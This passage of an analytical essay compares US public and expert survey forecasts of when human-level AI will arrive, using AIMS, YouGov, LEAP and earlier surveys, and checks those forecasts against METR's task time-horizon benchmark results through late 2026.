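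The direction of the question probably also accounts for much of the difference between two of YouGov's own results. In March 2024, 58% said that AI was likely to become more intelligent than people or already was. In October 2025, 61% said it was likely that AI never would. A change in opinion could also explain the difference, but opinion would have had to reverse while AI was improving quickly. The logical defence of the October 2025 answers therefore works for some respondents, but neither the 61% nor the 64% is a reliable count of people who hold the view in question.

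The table lists the main results by date. All the samples are of US adults.

| Survey | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS (Pauketat and colleagues) | Nov–Dec 2021 | 1,232 | Years until AI is sentient | Median 10 years |
| Public First (Dupont and colleagues) | March 2023 | 2,052 | When human-level AGI will arrive, in ranges of years | Average 2023–2029; 28% "already" |
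| AIMS (Pauketat and colleagues) | April–May 2023 | 1,169 | Years until AI is sentient | Median 5 years; 20% "already" |
| AIMS supplement (Pauketat and colleagues) | May–July 2023 | 1,099 | Years until the first AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence | Medians 2, 5 and 5 years; 34%, 23% and 24% "already" |
| YouGov | March 2024 | Not listed | Whether AI will become more intelligent than people | 44% likely; 14% "already" |
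| Public First (Dupont and colleagues) | Published May 2024 | Not listed | When AI will reach a human level of intelligence | 55% by the end of the 2030s |
| AIMS (Pauketat and colleagues) | Nov–Dec 2024 | 1,099 | Whether any existing AI is sentient | 17% yes |
| Future of Life Institute | Sept–Oct 2025 | 2,000 | When expert-level and superhuman AI will be developed, in ranges of years | 49% within 2 years; 49% within 5 years |
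| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | Not listed | Whether AI will never surpass human intelligence; whether it will do any intellectual task a human can | 61% likely; 64% likely |
| YouGov | 2026 | Not listed | How AI compares with the average person | 33% better; 29% worse |

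## Does the public expect human-level AI sooner than experts do?

In surveys before 2025, the public expected human-level AI decades earlier than experts did. Specialists polled by Müller and Bostrom in 2012 and 2013 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 put the 50% date at 2061, while the American public, surveyed in 2018, put it at 2026. The gap was even larger between researchers from different regions in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, where those from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74.

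The public and the researchers had answered different questions, but the AI researcher Toby Walsh asked experts and non-experts the same one. In Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2018), the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2061 among AI experts and 2039 among a group of news readers. The readers were interested in AI and were not a sample of the general public, but a difference in wording can't explain the 22-year gap.

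In 2023, the median AIMS respondent expected human-level AI in five years, or about 2028. That year's researcher survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gave 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. The public expected human-level AI 19 or 88 years sooner than the researchers, depending on the expert date used. Some of the gap comes from disagreement about what human-level AI means, since AIMS left the term undefined.

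The researchers' forecast date for tasks moved from 2061 to 2047 in seven years. Sarma and colleagues say it is unclear whether the researchers were responding to progress or following an old tendency to predict that AGI is 15 to 25 years away.

### The opposite result in LEAP

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three waves of the panel's survey, LEAP, which began in June 2025. The panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers.

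To build the public sample, the Forecasting Research Institute invited about 2,600 people who had been highly engaged in its earlier studies, some of which took weeks. It then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people with only a high school education, because it had too few of both. It weighted the sample by raking to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party, but these people were probably still more interested in forecasting than most Americans. The median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each survey and was paid $8, with a chance to win prizes for accuracy.

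The questions were much more specific than those in earlier polls, and many included current figures. For example, respondents forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, after being told that the existing share was 2%. The median forecast was 18% among experts and 10% among the public.

Murphy and colleagues compared the public with experts on 68 forecasts from 14 questions. The public expected significantly less progress in 71% of them and significantly more in 21%. The other 9% showed no significant difference. The 68 results are not independent, because a single question could produce as many as nine forecasts. A question about drugs discovered by AI produced four of the roughly 14 forecasts in which the public expected more progress. The public thought such drugs would make up 2.5% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2027, against the experts' 1.6%, but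 only 15% in 2040, against the experts' 25%.

The typical gap was modest. If you picked one expert and one member of the public at random, the expert would forecast faster progress about 58% of the time, ignoring ties.

In Wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about a benchmark run by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert needs. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is shorter, because it succeeds four times out of five only on easier tasks.

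According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. The public's answers to two questions in this wave are hard to reconcile. Their median forecasts imply that the 80% horizon will double from 1.5 hours in April to 3 hours by the end of 2026, but then take more than ten years to reach eight hours, which is less than one and a half further doublings. The experts' medians also imply a slowdown, but a much milder one. The median respondent may have differed between the two questions, so perhaps few individuals held both views. Or perhaps many people based their near-term forecast on recent figures and their long-term forecast on a general feeling that hard things take a long time.

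The institute's post on Wave 8 gives no AGI date for the public, so the evidence that LEAP's public expects slower progress than its experts comes from forecasts of specific abilities and effects. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave even odds of it happening by 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, but their even-odds year was 2047. After allowing for the 20% chance that panelists don't agree before 2100, the experts' overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. That is when their conditional chance, which was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%).

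Even the specific questions had exceptions. Panelists forecast when three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives median forecasts of 2031 for the public, 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters.

### The "rapid progress" question

The public also gave a higher average answer than experts, 26% compared with 23%, for the rapid scenario in one of LEAP's broadest questions. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

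The questionnaire behind these figures asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues first presented the figures as the probability that the rapid scenario would match reality best. The pseudonymous writer titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that a predicted share of panelists is not a probability of rapid progress.

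Suppose Ann and Ben both think rapid progress has a 20% chance. Ann expects 95% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% to choose it if it doesn't, so she should predict a share of 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 5% = 23%. Ben trusts the panel slightly less and expects 90% and 10%, so he should predict 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. Their predictions differ by 3 percentage points, as much as the experts' and the public's did, even though they agree on the chance of rapid progress.

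titotal also suspected that many respondents had misread the question, which ran to three and a half pages. Anyone who had no idea and divided the panel evenly among the three scenarios would have answered 33%, which would also raise the average.

The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question by saying that they will be able to score a forecast of the panel's votes, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. They also said the problem did not greatly affect their main findings, which seems right, since those findings are based on many other questions. But the 26% and 23% are very weak evidence that the public considers rapid progress more likely than experts do.

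### Why do the surveys disagree?

The table compares the main forecasts. Years are medians or 50% dates.

| Survey | Forecast | Public | Experts | Superforecasters | Same question for all groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2018; researchers, 2016 | HLMI | 2026 | 2061 | – | No |
| Walsh, 2018 | HLMI | 2039 | 2061 | – | Yes |
| AIMS and researchers, 2023 | Human-level AI; HLMI (every task) | About 2028 | 2047 | – | No |
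| LEAP, 2025 | Self-driving cars' share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 12% | 20% | 8% | Yes |
| LEAP, 2025 | AI-discovered drugs' share of new drug sales in 2040 | 15% | 25% | 45% | Yes |
| LEAP, Wave 4 | Three $10 billion companies with five or fewer employees | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | Yes |
| LEAP, 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 | Yes |

The timing of the surveys makes a change in public opinion an unlikely explanation for their difference. In the Future of Life Institute's poll of September and October 2025, about half of Americans expected expert-level AI within two years. LEAP's public respondents gave their slower forecasts in the same half of the year. LEAP also asked twice, nine months apart, about AI's impact by 2040, using a scale on which 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18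 to 7.25, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

The choice between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions doesn't explain the reversal either. Respondents gave dates in both Walsh's survey and LEAP, and the public's dates were earlier than experts' in Walsh's survey but later for LEAP's eight-hour tasks. On most of LEAP's fixed-years questions, the public also expected less than experts did. The format can still change the size of the gap between the public and experts.

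Loose definitions probably matter more, though they don't seem to explain everything. Someone who reads "human-level" may imagine a machine that is easier to build than the one a researcher has in mind. A question about the share of taxi rides in self-driving cars leaves less room for interpretation. If definitions explained the whole gap, the public would be ahead of experts on broad questions and behind on specific ones. But on the very broad question of whether AI would be at least a "technology of the century" by 2040, LEAP's public gave a 43% chance, compared with the experts' 63%. The public was slightly ahead on the specific question about tiny companies.

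Another possibility is that unsure people stay close to whatever number is in front of them. In the 2018 survey, the middle of the scale was a very early forecast on the ten-year question. In LEAP, someone who read that AI assisted 2% of work hours and answered slightly higher would have forecast slow progress. The same uncertainty could make the public's forecasts look early in one survey and late in the other. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 2018 answers rose with the horizon. LEAP also gave everyone the current figures, so its results can't show what the public would have said without them.

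The samples also differed. People who have spent weeks on forecasting exercises may have learned to be wary of dramatic predictions. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference in how much progress was expected by members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies and those who had forecast badly. That makes careless answers a less likely cause. But everyone in the comparison had taken part in forecasting studies, so it can't show how they differ from the people YouGov interviewed. The mix of experts seems to matter less, since only 32 of 408 comparisons between types of expert were statistically significant, not many more than chance would produce.

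The data therefore suggest that neither a change in opinion nor the question format is the main cause. They can't separate the effects of definitions, current figures and samples, because LEAP differed from the earlier polls in all three. Asking LEAP's public the 2018 question would help, because if their average ten-year estimate were also near 54%, the sample would be an unlikely explanation.

### How accurate have the forecasts been?

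In 2018, the public gave HLMI even odds of arriving by 2026. As of early December 2026, it has not arrived. How close it is depends on how one reads "better than the median human at each task". Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on real work from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

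Those failures are relative to skilled professionals, though, and the median American couldn't design a useful AI evaluation either. The 2018 definition also covers manual work, which is the clearest obstacle if the definition is taken literally.

We can learn little about a forecaster from a 50% forecast that doesn't come true. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. If 2026 ends without HLMI, someone who gave it a 10% chance of arriving by then will score 0.01. The researchers, whose 50% date was 2061, will have done better than the public on this forecast.

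The public's forecast of 54% for 2028 cannot be checked yet. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Such AI would not by itself be HLMI, because AI research is only one occupation. Based on what it had seen by September, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

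Experts' forecasts of AI progress have tended to be too low on nearer-term, more measurable questions. Murphy and colleagues note that in 2022, both experts and superforecasters significantly underestimated how much AI would progress by 2025.

The Wave 8 forecasts already look too low. The median forecasts for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 were 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's median.

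In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. But the 27-hour horizon is for 50% success, while the LEAP forecasts are for 80%. An 80% horizon is often several times shorter. If it is more than 3.4 times shorter here, it is still below eight hours.

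Another estimate comes from the growth rate. If the 80% horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, it would pass eight hours in about October 2026. This estimate is rough because the November update added new and harder tasks, and the 80% horizon may not grow at that rate. Together, the two estimates suggest that AI was close to eight hours in November and may have passed it.

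ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress. Unless progress slows sharply, models should reach the eight-hour mark by some time in 2027. That is before the superforecasters' median of 2028, about three years before the experts' median and about ten years before the public's.

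Extending the trend would probably have beaten all three groups' forecasts. METR's earlier results showed time horizons doubling about every four months. At that rate, the 1.5-hour horizon that panelists were given in April 2026 would reach eight hours in early 2027. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cited a long-term study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude extrapolation.

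Success on METR's benchmark doesn't mean that AI can reliably do a day's work in an office. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with OpenAI's and Google's own data on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the length found inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as that found inside Google. The public's forecast of 2037 is probably far too late for the benchmark, which the question asked about, but it may be less wrong about ordinary work.
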